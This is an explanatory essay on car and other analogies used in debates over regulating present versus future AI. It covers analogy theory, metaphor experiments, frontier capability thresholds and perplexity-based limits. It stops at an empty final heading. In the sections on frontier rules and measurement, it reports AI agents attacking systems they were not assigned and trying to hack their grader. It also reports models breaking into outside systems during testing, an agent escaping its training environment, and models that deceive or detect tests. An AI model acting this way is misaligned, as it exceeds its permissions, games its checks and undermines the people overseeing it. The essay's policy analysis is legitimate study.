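# Seat belts and driverless cars: analogies for regulating present and future AI

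## What the seat-belt comparison claims and how such arguments work

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation is the law and policy that governs how companies build, sell and use AI systems. People have long disagreed about which systems it should cover. Some want binding rules for the AI already in use, such as chatbots and the software that sorts job applications. Others want special rules mainly for more powerful systems that developers may build later, because they expect those systems to pose the gravest dangers. People on several sides of this dispute draw analogies to car safety. One such analogy, the seat-belt comparison, likens regulating only future AI to setting standards for driverless cars while requiring no seat belts in the ordinary cars on sale.

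### The argument and its reverse

The comparison circulates without an identifiable author, usually as a single sentence. Set out in full, it runs roughly like this:

1. Ordinary cars injure people now, and seat belts are a known and affordable way to reduce the injuries.
2. A government that wrote standards for driverless cars but required no belts in ordinary ones would leave those injuries as they were, however good the standards.
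3. AI systems in use now also harm people, and known, affordable measures would reduce the harm.
4. A government that writes rules only for future AI likewise leaves the present harm as it was.
5. So rules for future AI are not enough, and existing AI needs binding rules as well.

The seat-belt comparison is not an argument against driverless-car standards. Some versions add a carmaker that welcomes those standards, which cost it nothing because it has no driverless cars to sell, but resists seat belts, which make every car it builds more expensive. These versions suggest that AI companies ask for rules on future systems because such rules cost them nothing for now. This claim about motive needs its own evidence. A selfish carmaker might still be backing good standards, and ordinary cars would need seat belts even if the carmaker were sincere.

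The comparison also supports an argument in the other direction. A seat belt protects a passenger in a crash, but it does nothing about a driving computer that fails to recognise a pedestrian. A government that required only seat belts would not address failures peculiar to driverless cars. Similarly, a government that regulated only today's AI might not address dangers that appear only in more capable systems. Anyone who accepts both arguments should want the law to cover both today's AI and more capable systems, though that leaves open what the rules should require and when legislators should write them.

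Present AI means systems already on the market or in use when people debate a rule. Future AI means systems more capable than any yet released, including ones that nobody has built. A model can be future AI when legislators draft a bill and present AI when they vote on it. Selective regulation means special, binding rules for one of these groups while the other falls under general law or none. An ex ante rule is a requirement that a company must meet before it sells or uses a product, such as a law that makes carmakers fit seat belts. An ex post remedy is liability, a recall or a penalty after harm or a defect appears. Someone can therefore agree that present AI does harm and still reject the seat-belt argument's conclusion, on the ground that lawsuits and penalties deal with the harm well enough.

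OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) sets out a version of the position that the seat-belt comparison is used against. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote it when all three were leaders of the company, which makes ChatGPT. They proposed an international authority, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear sites, with power to inspect and audit AI projects above a capability threshold and to restrict their use. A capability threshold is a level of ability, or a stand-in such as the computing power used in training, above which special rules apply. They wanted no licences or audits below it. They wrote that the systems of the time carried risks on a par with other internet technologies, and that applying similar standards to weaker systems would weaken the focus on the dangerous ones. But they also said that society must reduce the risks of present AI, and they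 thought the approaches it was likely to take were appropriate. A critic who uses the seat-belt comparison has to show that those approaches fall short.

Kevin Drum objected the next day in *Should AI be regulated?*, a post on his blog Jabberwocking that didn't mention seat belts. He complained that all of OpenAI's profitable products would escape regulation while the rules waited for systems that were the better part of twenty years away. His complaint is weaker if those systems arrive sooner, and OpenAI thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert level in most fields within ten years.

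A more recent example is *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (2026), in which the technology journalist Brian Merchant attacked a bill that the AI company Anthropic had pitched to American lawmakers. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Merchant pointed out that the bill would not cover any of the incidents of summer 2026 in which AI systems "went rogue", including one that involved a hack of another company. The bill's threshold depends on the size of the harm, not the date, so a model already on sale could meet it. The comparison to a car without seat belts applies to the smaller harms that fall below the threshold.

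### How to test an argument by analogy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) defines an analogical argument as one that cites accepted similarities between two systems to support the conclusion that they are alike in some further way. The familiar system, here cars, is called the source, and the other, here AI, is the target. The support varies in strength and seldom amounts to proof. The current version of the entry also distinguishes between using an analogy to suggest an idea and using it to justify one. The seat-belt comparison easily suggests ideas, since it prompts the question of which cheap protections today's AI lacks, but using it to justify them is harder.

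In the crudest form of argument by analogy, two things share some properties, the first has another property, and so the second is taken to have it too. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher John Norton calls this "bare analogy" and observes that it allows too many inferences. For example, cars and AI systems are both expensive to develop and both come from large companies, but it doesn't follow that AI systems need tyres because cars do.

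In the 1960s the philosopher Mary Hesse offered a more discriminating account of analogy. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* describes how Hesse put the source and the target in two columns of a table. Horizontal relations link an item in one column to its counterpart in the other, and vertical relations link the items within a column. Hesse's best-known illustration compares sound with light, where an echo corresponds to a reflection, loudness to brightness, and pitch to colour. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, such a comparison is fruitful when the corresponding parts are similar and causal relations connect the items within each column.

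The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed a related theory of how people understand analogies, called structure-mapping theory. It holds that an analogy carries over relationships between objects, while the objects' own attributes can differ. A battery is like a reservoir because each stores something that it can later release, though the two differ in shape and size. Physical differences between cars and software are therefore no objection to the seat-belt comparison.

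The philosopher Paul Bartha thought that Hesse's approach relied too much on the horizontal relations and on vague notions of what makes an analogy good. In Bartha's own model, the arguer first states explicitly how the shared features are connected, in the source, to the feature being carried over. The arguer then checks whether the same connection could hold in the target or whether some difference breaks it. Such a difference is a disanalogy, and other differences can be ignored. Norton doubts that any formal template, including Bartha's, can capture every good analogy and exclude every bad one. In practice the two views are similar, because both require knowing how the source works.

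Someone might argue that because foam helmets protect cyclists, they will also protect people on electric scooters. Both kinds of rider have a bare head above a hard road and travel at perhaps 20 kilometres an hour, but scooters have smaller wheels, a motor and usually no saddle. Whether these differences matter depends on why helmets work for cyclists. When a cyclist's head hits the ground at modest speed, the foam crushes and absorbs energy, and it would do the same in a similar fall from a scooter. The saddle is irrelevant, and the motor matters only if it makes the fall faster. The argument is weaker for a motorcycle on a motorway, even though a motorcycle's saddle and large wheels make it look more like a bicycle than a scooter does, because the same foam would absorb too little energy at that speed. Even for scooters, the argument shows only that helmets would reduce injuries. Whether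 the law should require them also depends on how burdensome the rule would be and how much weight one gives to a rider's freedom to go without.

The seat-belt comparison fits into Hesse's two columns like this:

| Cars (source) | AI (target) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary cars on sale | Present AI |
| Driverless cars still to come | Future AI |
| Injuries in crashes | Harm from systems in use |
| Seat belts | Known, affordable protections |
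| Belts reduce injuries whether or not driverless cars arrive | The protections reduce harm whether or not more powerful AI arrives |

The first four rows are horizontal matches and are easy to accept. The last row states the vertical relation, which the argument depends on. For cars, this relation is a fact about a particular device, but for AI it is unproven until someone names the protection, shows that it works, and shows that existing law does not already require it. The fourth row partly obscures this difficulty, because "seat belt" refers to one device while "protections" could refer to many. AI also changes much faster than cars do, which may be another disanalogy.

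Comparing AI to something other than cars can change what is at issue. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, returned to a parody of people who treat AI's present harms as a reason to dismiss its future ones. In the parody, someone notes that climate change is already contributing to hurricanes and wildfires, and concludes that nobody needs to worry about famine in 2100. A reader, Eugene Norman, replied that present and future climate change are stages of the same process, whereas nothing guarantees that narrow AI leads to superintelligence. In Hesse's terms, Norman is attacking a vertical relation, which is the right kind of objection whether or not it succeeds. The seat-belt comparison leaves this question open. It treats the ordinary car and the driverless car as two products, each with its own hazards. If AI is more like the climate, with each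 system growing out of the last, then rules for present AI might also serve as early drafts of rules for future AI, a benefit that the seat-belt comparison leaves out.

### Looser images and what they do to policy

Most car imagery in the AI debate is less developed than this. A column in the Financial Times, *It's clear we won't regulate AI for safety's sake* (2026), ends with humanity speeding down a highway at 300 miles an hour in an autonomous vehicle without seatbelts or headlights. The image conveys alarm but supports no particular rule, and it would suit a column about present AI or future AI equally well. In *The Real AI Fear*, the Wall Street Journal columnist Andy Kessler (2026) called OpenAI and Anthropic the Mercedes and BMW of artificial intelligence. The joke introduces an argument about liability. Both carmakers had German approval for a system that lets drivers take their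 eyes off the road, and both paused it in 2026, citing costs. Kessler is convinced that they actually did so because of liability, since a crash in that mode would probably count as the carmaker's fault. He holds that liability pushes companies towards safety much more effectively than regulation does. His case for ex post remedies depends on a guess about why two companies changed their plans, and it draws on the same industry that others cite in support of ex ante rules.

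Seat belts have been used to support different conclusions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses them to argue that safety and innovation need not conflict, since belt laws did not make American carmakers less competitive than foreign ones. The Washington Examiner's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* presents belts as an incremental measure whose benefits are limited as long as imperfect humans drive.

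People who study technology law are familiar with this flexibility. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a literature review by Matthijs Maas, collects 55 analogies for AI and sorts them by what they describe: what AI is (a brain, a black box), how it works, how people relate to it (as a tool or an animal), what it is for, and what it does to society. The review has no separate entry for cars as a model for safety law. The closest entries are AI as a product and AI as a new internal combustion engine.

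Maas argues that such images affect policy at five points. First, they influence what people invent. On one account, the phrase "computer on wheels" helped to sustain engineers' support for electric vehicles after General Motors cancelled its EV1. Second, they draw some academic fields towards a technology, which influences which of its effects get studied. Third, they help to decide which problems reach the political agenda. Vivid accounts of injuries, for example, boosted the campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines. Fourth, they favour some remedies over others. Fifth, they enter legislation and the courts. In copyright suits over image generators, the plaintiffs called the software a collage tool, while others compared it to an inspector who measures works of art without copying them.

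Maas warns that calling AI a product suggests that product-safety law will fit it, though that law may miss dangers that arise during development and harms to fundamental rights that do not look like consumer injuries. The seat-belt comparison also treats AI as a product, since manufacturers fit belts to a finished product. The Institute for Law & AI review also maintains that a metaphor cannot, in a sense, be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That may be true of a metaphor on its own, but an argument built on one has premises that can be false.

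The best-known evidence on how strongly such images sway people comes from *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011). In the first of its five experiments, 485 students read a paragraph about rising crime in a fictional city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting the city, with identical statistics in both versions. When asked what the city should do, 74 percent of the beast group proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56 percent of the virus group. The rest favoured social reform. Only 15 students named the metaphor as an influence on their answer.

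In a second experiment, conducted online, the texts differed by only one word, and the result was 71 percent against 54. In the third, participants gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a text that contained neither word, and the gap disappeared. In the fourth, participants were asked which part of the problem they would investigate further, and 40 percent of the beast group chose policing or prisons, compared with 22 percent of the virus group. In the fifth, the metaphor came at the end of the text and made no significant difference. Thibodeau and Boroditsky inferred that a metaphor works by shaping how people understand what they read next. Their later paper, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, reported an effect even among people who could not remember which metaphor they had seen.

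Other researchers have had trouble finding the effect. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States. They added a neutral version of the text ("Crime is a problem") and versions without the other figurative phrases that might have supported the metaphor. In the first two experiments they also recorded people's preferences before they read the text. They found no effect of the metaphor. Reading about crime made people favor enforcement more, whichever version they saw. The first three experiments could have missed a small effect, so they made the fourth large enough to detect one.

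Thibodeau and Boroditsky then reanalysed the Dutch team's data, classifying the answers differently, and recovered their original effect, according to *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016). By Christmann and Göhring's account, their own study of 115 participants succeeded, but the result is fragile. The difference was significant only in a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in the predicted direction alone. Even then, they had to exclude the 26 percent of answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally, which the original procedure had included.

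The effect, if it exists, is probably small and depends on how researchers sort the answers. Even in the original experiment, most people who read about a virus still wanted enforcement. None of these studies tested legislators or used an argument whose premises readers could inspect, so they are weak evidence that a comparison to seat belts will win a vote on AI.

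## The case for special rules for more powerful AI and ordinary law for the rest

### The position in 2023

The seat-belt comparison is used to argue against applying special rules only to AI systems above a capability threshold. Under that approach, existing law on products and businesses, such as consumer protection and liability for negligence, would apply to systems below the threshold.

In 2023, OpenAI proposed an international inspectorate for systems "dramatically more capable" than artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that matches people at most intellectual work. It also wanted the leading developers to coordinate, perhaps through a joint project set up by governments or an agreement to cap how much the most advanced models could improve each year. Companies would first adopt parts of the inspectorate's likely rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then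 impose them. Inspectors could find large projects by tracking computing power and energy use. They would deal only with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and would let each country decide questions such as what an AI may say. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever did not propose stopping the technology. They thought that would take something like global surveillance, and that even this might fail.

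Less than two months later, Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues made an academic case for this position in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models (general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks) that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. They argued that such models are hard to govern for three reasons: dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly, even after release; developers do not know how to reliably prevent a released model from doing harm; and models can spread quickly, through theft or open publication, after which nobody can recall them. They proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report so that regulators could anticipate developments, and enforcement powers that might include licences.

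Their definition of frontier AI covered general systems whose dangers nobody could list in advance. It left out narrow models, even dangerous ones. For example, they thought more targeted rules would better suit a model built only to find toxic compounds.

### Why treat the most capable systems differently

Much of the case for special rules depends on how large the harm could be. Suing after the harm works when the victims survive and the company can afford to pay. Suppose a company with assets of $50 billion releases a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion. But the company cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion, and if it considers only its own finances, it will treat the danger as a tenth of its true size. Kessler's confidence in liability is much better justified for car crashes than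 for a case like this. Compulsory insurance could close part of the gap, but it could not compensate anyone after human extinction.

Some people who hold this position think damage on this scale is close. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the incident hurt no one and cost little. But he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's forecast, but the liability argument requires only a modest chance that it is right.

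General law may also miss some of the dangers. Much product law starts to apply when a product reaches a customer, but The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* noted that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into outside systems, or tried to, while their developers were still testing them. Hacking laws generally punish people who intend to break in, and in such a case perhaps no person intended to. A rule that applies during development would fill this gap, but legislators could apply it to every developer. Limiting it to models above a capability threshold is justified only if the danger is concentrated among the most capable models.

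Applying the special rules to all AI would also burden companies that don't build powerful systems. An audit costs a small company a much larger share of its budget than it costs a large one, and a startup that sells a scheduling assistant poses no risk of losing control of a superintelligence. Regulators also have limited staff, and inspectors who spend time on scheduling assistants have less for models that might help someone build a weapon. This part of the argument assumes that ordinary law handles scheduling assistants, hiring software and today's chatbots well enough, which critics deny.

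### From future systems to current ones

In 2023 no AI model on the market reached the proposed threshold for special rules. By 2026 some of the people who had proposed that threshold believed that current models had reached it.

Amodei's change of mind is the best documented. He writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic judged the dangers in 2023 and 2024 too indistinct for detailed rules, which might have produced pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. It therefore supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. He came to favor binding rules because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability he took as proof that such systems now mattered to national security. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks,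 biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release based on the results, but only for those four risks.

Amodei likened this scheme to the regulation of cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people when companies build or run them badly. He expected that a later generation of AI might be more like nuclear material and need harsher rules, but he did not want to write those rules yet. In his version of the car analogy, the most advanced models of 2026 are ordinary cars, already on the road and due for an inspection. The seat-belt comparison treats special rules for powerful AI as driverless-car standards, which fits OpenAI's 2023 statement better than Amodei's proposal. Someone who thinks hiring software needs its own rules can still object to both, because both leave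 that software to general law.

OpenAI moved in the same direction. *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (OpenAI, 2026), published in June, called for a national framework built on existing state laws, a stronger federal body for testing frontier models, and a wider plan to make the country resilient to attacks that use AI. On 9 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer went further in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), asking Congress to pass mandatory rules before it adjourned. These would include common tests, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and incident reports. He also wanted shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors without human help. The rules would bind only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier.

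The same post endorsed a California bill on companion chatbots, which would require age checks, risk assessments, independent audits and parental controls to protect children and teenagers. These chatbots are already on sale, and the danger they pose to a lonely teenager depends little on whether they cross a capability threshold. So OpenAI's position, at least by 2026, was roughly that general law should govern existing products by default, with exceptions where a particular harm seemed to call for them.

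In his September essay, Amodei also called for slower AI development. The models of 2026 could deceive, cheat and hack, so he thought an extra year or two of studying them might greatly reduce the danger. He thought the calls to slow down in 2023 had made little sense, because developers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. Studying the models of that period to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology. His plan had three steps: place outside evaluators inside each company with access like an employee's, set common standards and limits on speed among companies in democracies, and try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

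On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and let outside evaluators work inside the company. The law would also prevent AI from completely taking over its own improvement and limit the pace of the most advanced work overall. Congress had passed little AI legislation by then, but Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the outlook could change in January, when Democrats were due to take control of both chambers.

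### Whether thresholds entrench the leading firms

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, attacked this approach in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), largely a reply to Anderljung and colleagues. He compared a general-purpose model to a pen or a computer, because its maker cannot guarantee that nobody will use it for harm. He argued that requiring a licence to develop such models would therefore mostly determine who gets to have them. Employees of the licensed companies and some officials would have the full model, while everyone else would have a restricted version or none. He preferred to regulate harmful uses and keep the technology open, so that the rest of society could study it and defend itself.

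The expectation that AI will be very powerful motivates licensing, but it also strengthens the objection. A few companies with privileged access to moderately powerful AI would be an ordinary competition problem. But if AI becomes as powerful as OpenAI's founders expected, those companies would have close to a monopoly on power, and other people would have strong reason to try to seize it.

By 2026 critics were making a more commercial version of the complaint. The Next Web observed that OpenAI was asking Congress to require things that well-resourced labs already do. A smaller company would have to build a department to comply. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race, and preparing to sell shares to the public, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the race down. Karpf agreed with Amodei that competition was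 pushing companies towards recklessness, but objected to letting the industry police itself.

Lehane answered that startups and researchers far from the frontier would have nothing to comply with. He also argued that frontier labs already set most of their own rules, so public standards and independent checks would take power away from them. The exemption works well for a small company that stays small, but it helps less when a challenger grows to the threshold and faces established rivals with years of practice with audits. Even then, a company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to have it tested, and computing costs seem a far higher barrier than paperwork costs.

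Howard's worry about access is harder to answer. Lehane said that frontier rules should not become a way to restrict open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. But a government cannot reverse the release of a model that thousands of people have copied. Under Amodei's scheme, officials would therefore have to stop a dangerous open model before publication, leaving the full version with its developer. The loss of openness would be small if few models proved dangerous in testing, but if many did, safety testing would create Howard's two-tier world. People who accept that outcome have to believe that universal access is more dangerous than control by a few supervised companies. This seems plausible for a model that could help build a biological weapon, but much less so for one that is merely good at finding flaws in software, since defenders need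 that ability too.

### What to measure

A threshold also needs a measurable quantity, and the simplest is the number of calculations used to train a model. Anderljung and colleagues gave 10^26 operations as an example, and several statutes now use similar thresholds. A developer knows the figure before training starts, so a regulator can act before the model exists. But the figure is an imperfect guide to what the model will be able to do. Better methods produce the same ability with fewer operations, and a narrow model for designing toxins might need very few. Testing a finished model measures the danger more directly, but it happens later, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

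OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026). He argued that most of what modern AI can do comes from a single process, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Developers test how well pretraining has gone by giving the model text it has never seen and recording the probability *p* it assigned to each actual next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is the average of −ln *p* over all the tokens, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

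OpenAI runs this test on private computer code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics when their loss reached about 0.76. On the usual definition, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1, which looks small for such a difference in ability. Pachocki expected further "transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68 but did not know what they would be.

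Pachocki expected the tools for supervising models to get worse over the same range. Developers now catch much bad behaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and he thought this method was becoming less reliable. He therefore proposed common limits, based on perplexity "and other measurements", that no developer would cross until researchers had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

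Altman and Brockman built on this idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes their two principles, that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. OpenAI wanted shared rules so that cautious companies would not fall behind. It said that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a closed training environment, and that the pause had hurt its competitive position.

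Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes thought the proposal amounted to no limits at all. That is a fair description of the proposal as it stood, but it is too harsh on the principle, which would forbid something definite once someone supplied the numbers. The proposal was also for an agreement among companies, and it would become selective regulation only if a government made it binding.

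Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures. Kaplan considered loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it does not reflect anything that happens after pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for outputs that score well, and models learn much of their skill at science and programming there. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but Anthropic's internal capability index puts GPT-4o at 127 and o1 at 142.5. Kaplan warned that a cap on pretraining alone would push companies into more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". One reason to share his concern is that reinforcement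 learning can teach a model to satisfy the scorer by any available means. The agents in the summer incident, for example, tried to hack the program that graded them.

The companies' figures are not comparable either, since each company tests on its own code. Davidmanheim (2026) explained on the forum LessWrong, in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, that companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, with a total loss of 800. If one company splits the file into 1,000 tokens, its average loss is 0.80. If the other splits it into 1,250, its average is 0.64, and its model appears to have passed Pachocki's danger zone while the first, which is equally good, appears not to be near it. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make its models look more advanced than they are. Companies could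 fix this by averaging over characters and agreeing on a common test file, which they would all have to keep out of their training data.

Changing the units would not solve Kaplan's main problem, and Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives some evidence of its size. Ivanov estimated how quickly open-weight reasoning models become more capable when the perplexity of the underlying pretrained model stays the same. They improved about 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same held for the leading companies, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure that it would hold, particularly once a cap left companies no other way to improve their models. A cap that halved the speed would still provide the extra time Amodei wanted, but not the stopping point Pachocki had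 called for.

A more promising reply is to use the crude computing-power threshold only to decide which models must be tested, as Amodei's June proposal does. The test results then determine whether the government may intervene. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer loses some time and pays an assessor's fee. It is more serious if a dangerous model falls below the threshold, because it never gets tested. Regulators could lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, but each reduction would bring in more of the small developers it was supposed to spare.

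## The case that existing AI needs binding rules too

If AI rules apply only above a capability threshold, general law alone covers every system below it. People who use the seat-belt comparison argue that these systems need more than general law because they already do harm and some of the remedies are known. Many of them also distrust companies that ask for rules only on products they do not yet sell.

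In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on language models, and four of its authors objected. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) wrote that the harms of AI "are real and present" and come from the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed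 them. One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

Critics in this debate often conflate three claims: that the law should regulate present AI, that people who want rules only for future AI are insincere, and that attention to future AI displaces action on present AI. Each could be true while the others are false. Kevin Drum, for example, accused OpenAI of insincerity but doubted that anyone could regulate AI effectively. The seat-belt comparison supports only the claim that the law should regulate present AI.

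### Observed harms and known remedies

Some of the best-known harms involve children. Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine were teenagers who killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots. Focus group participants repeatedly brought up these two deaths in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a study of how Americans respond to warnings about AI. Critics also point to software that reproduces social prejudice, faked images and the loss of privacy.

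When a harm has already occurred, legislators can study how it happened, which suggests what to change, and count cases before and after a rule takes effect to see whether the rule worked. They cannot do either for a catastrophe that has never occurred. If a law required companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to a human counsellor, for example, researchers could within a few years compare what happened to those users with what had happened to earlier ones.

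A defender of general law can reply that it already deals with such cases. Raine's death led to a lawsuit, and companies also fear for their reputations. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note that Google took an image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, which the company's chief executive called "unacceptable". Anyone could see what was wrong with those pictures, but an applicant rejected by hiring software usually doesn't know why, and is not the software company's customer. A bias may show up only when someone compares thousands of applications, which no single applicant can do. The case for an ex ante rule, such as a compulsory audit, is therefore much stronger for hiring software than for a picture generator.

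The remedies are less certain than the harms. Watermarks help only when the people who make fakes use tools that add them, and a company can disclose a great deal without making its product safer. An audit can show that software rejects more women than men, but somebody has to decide which differences are unfair, a judgement that seat belts don't require. Still, a rule can be worth having even if it works less well than a seat belt, and governments can learn by trying modest rules.

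### Milk and washing machines

In October 2026 Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, which sells AI, made a similar comparison. He told the BBC that washing machines had to meet more safety rules than AI did, and that every carton of milk in a grocery store is subject to safety rules and inspection. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*, reported that Smith thought voluntary pledges were a good step but no longer enough. He wanted an emergency brake on any AI system that controls autonomous devices or critical infrastructure. He also wanted a legal duty to tell victims when AI agents break into their systems, as already happens after a data breach. He considered it most important that government evaluators approve frontier models before release.

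Smith had been using the milk comparison for years. In Euronews' *Microsoft President on how AI is going to change life* (2024), he asked whether the most powerful technology in the world shouldn't have at least as much regulation as a carton of milk. The line is effective, but counting rules shows little about whether more would help. Inspecting milk works because scientists know which bacteria make people ill, how to find them and how to kill them with heat. People who evaluate a frontier model may not know which dangerous abilities to look for. Smith told the BBC that "we know how to do this for other products". That is a good reason to set up an inspectorate, but a weaker reason to expect it to find those abilities.

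Smith's demands also overlap only partly with those of Gebru and colleagues. The brake and the duty to tell victims would apply to systems already in operation, but none of his three measures would do much about biased hiring software. In February 2026, Smith said that AI companies did not need laws to do the right thing on child safety and the future of work (Hersey, 2026, *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do*). This falls short of opposing such laws, but it places him closer to Amodei, who would reserve special rules for a few severe dangers.

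Smith thought the government already had some control over AI. In July he complained that the United States had "regulation without transparent or complete rules" and that businesses could not plan without a rulebook, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s Brad Smith* (2026). A company may want binding rules because they are predictable, which is a different reason from preventing harm but can lead to the same law.

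### What a company gives up

Drum's post on Jabberwocking is an early and unusually clear accusation of insincerity against Sam Altman. In May 2023, Altman told the US Senate that AI posed significant dangers and ought to be regulated. Days later, OpenAI published its proposal for superintelligence, which would exempt weaker systems from licences and audits. Drum concluded that Altman was being "disingenuous", presenting himself as reasonable while in practice "advocating for the Wild West".

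The charge depends on the fact that a rule on future products costs a company nothing for now. But a sincere company and a cynical one could both ask for such a rule, so the request doesn't show which kind a company is. Drum needed more evidence. The contrast between Altman's testimony and OpenAI's text provides only a little, because a person can believe that AI is dangerous and that the products of 2023 were not.

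Drum's forecast made the charge seem stronger. He put human-level AI ten or fifteen years away and superintelligence later, which made rules for superintelligence "pie in the sky". As of late 2026, that forecast looks far too slow. OpenAI's models solve open problems in mathematics, and the company's leaders have proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, which would be an odd priority if they didn't expect it until the 2040s. The rules that OpenAI asked for in 2023 could well have restricted its work within a few years.

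Drum's wider complaint still holds, however, even though the forecast failed, because the case for regulating present AI does not depend on superintelligence being far away. Rules for superintelligence would not cover hiring software in 2026 or in 2043, since it would be below the threshold in both years. Similarly, ordinary cars will keep crashing after driverless cars appear.

A reader who commented under Drum's post said that a company sincere about regulation would propose model legislation. Anthropic did so in 2026, though Brian Merchant complained that its bill would have covered none of that summer's incidents. Another reader suspected that companies sometimes call for regulation to burden their competitors. That may be true of some proposals, but it is a different accusation from Drum's, since a rule that burdens nobody cannot hold back a competitor.

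Swoboda and colleagues doubt that companies talk about extinction to protect their current products. That would be risky, since frightened legislators might regulate those products too. Tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of what they sold. Swoboda and colleagues also cite a 2024 complaint to the US securities regulator, in which whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's staff agreements kept employees from warning regulators about safety risks. They take this as a sign that the company wanted less discussion of every danger. The complaint is weak evidence either way, because a company could silence its employees about particular problems while its executives spoke freely about remote ones.

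### Whether worry about the future crowds out worry about the present

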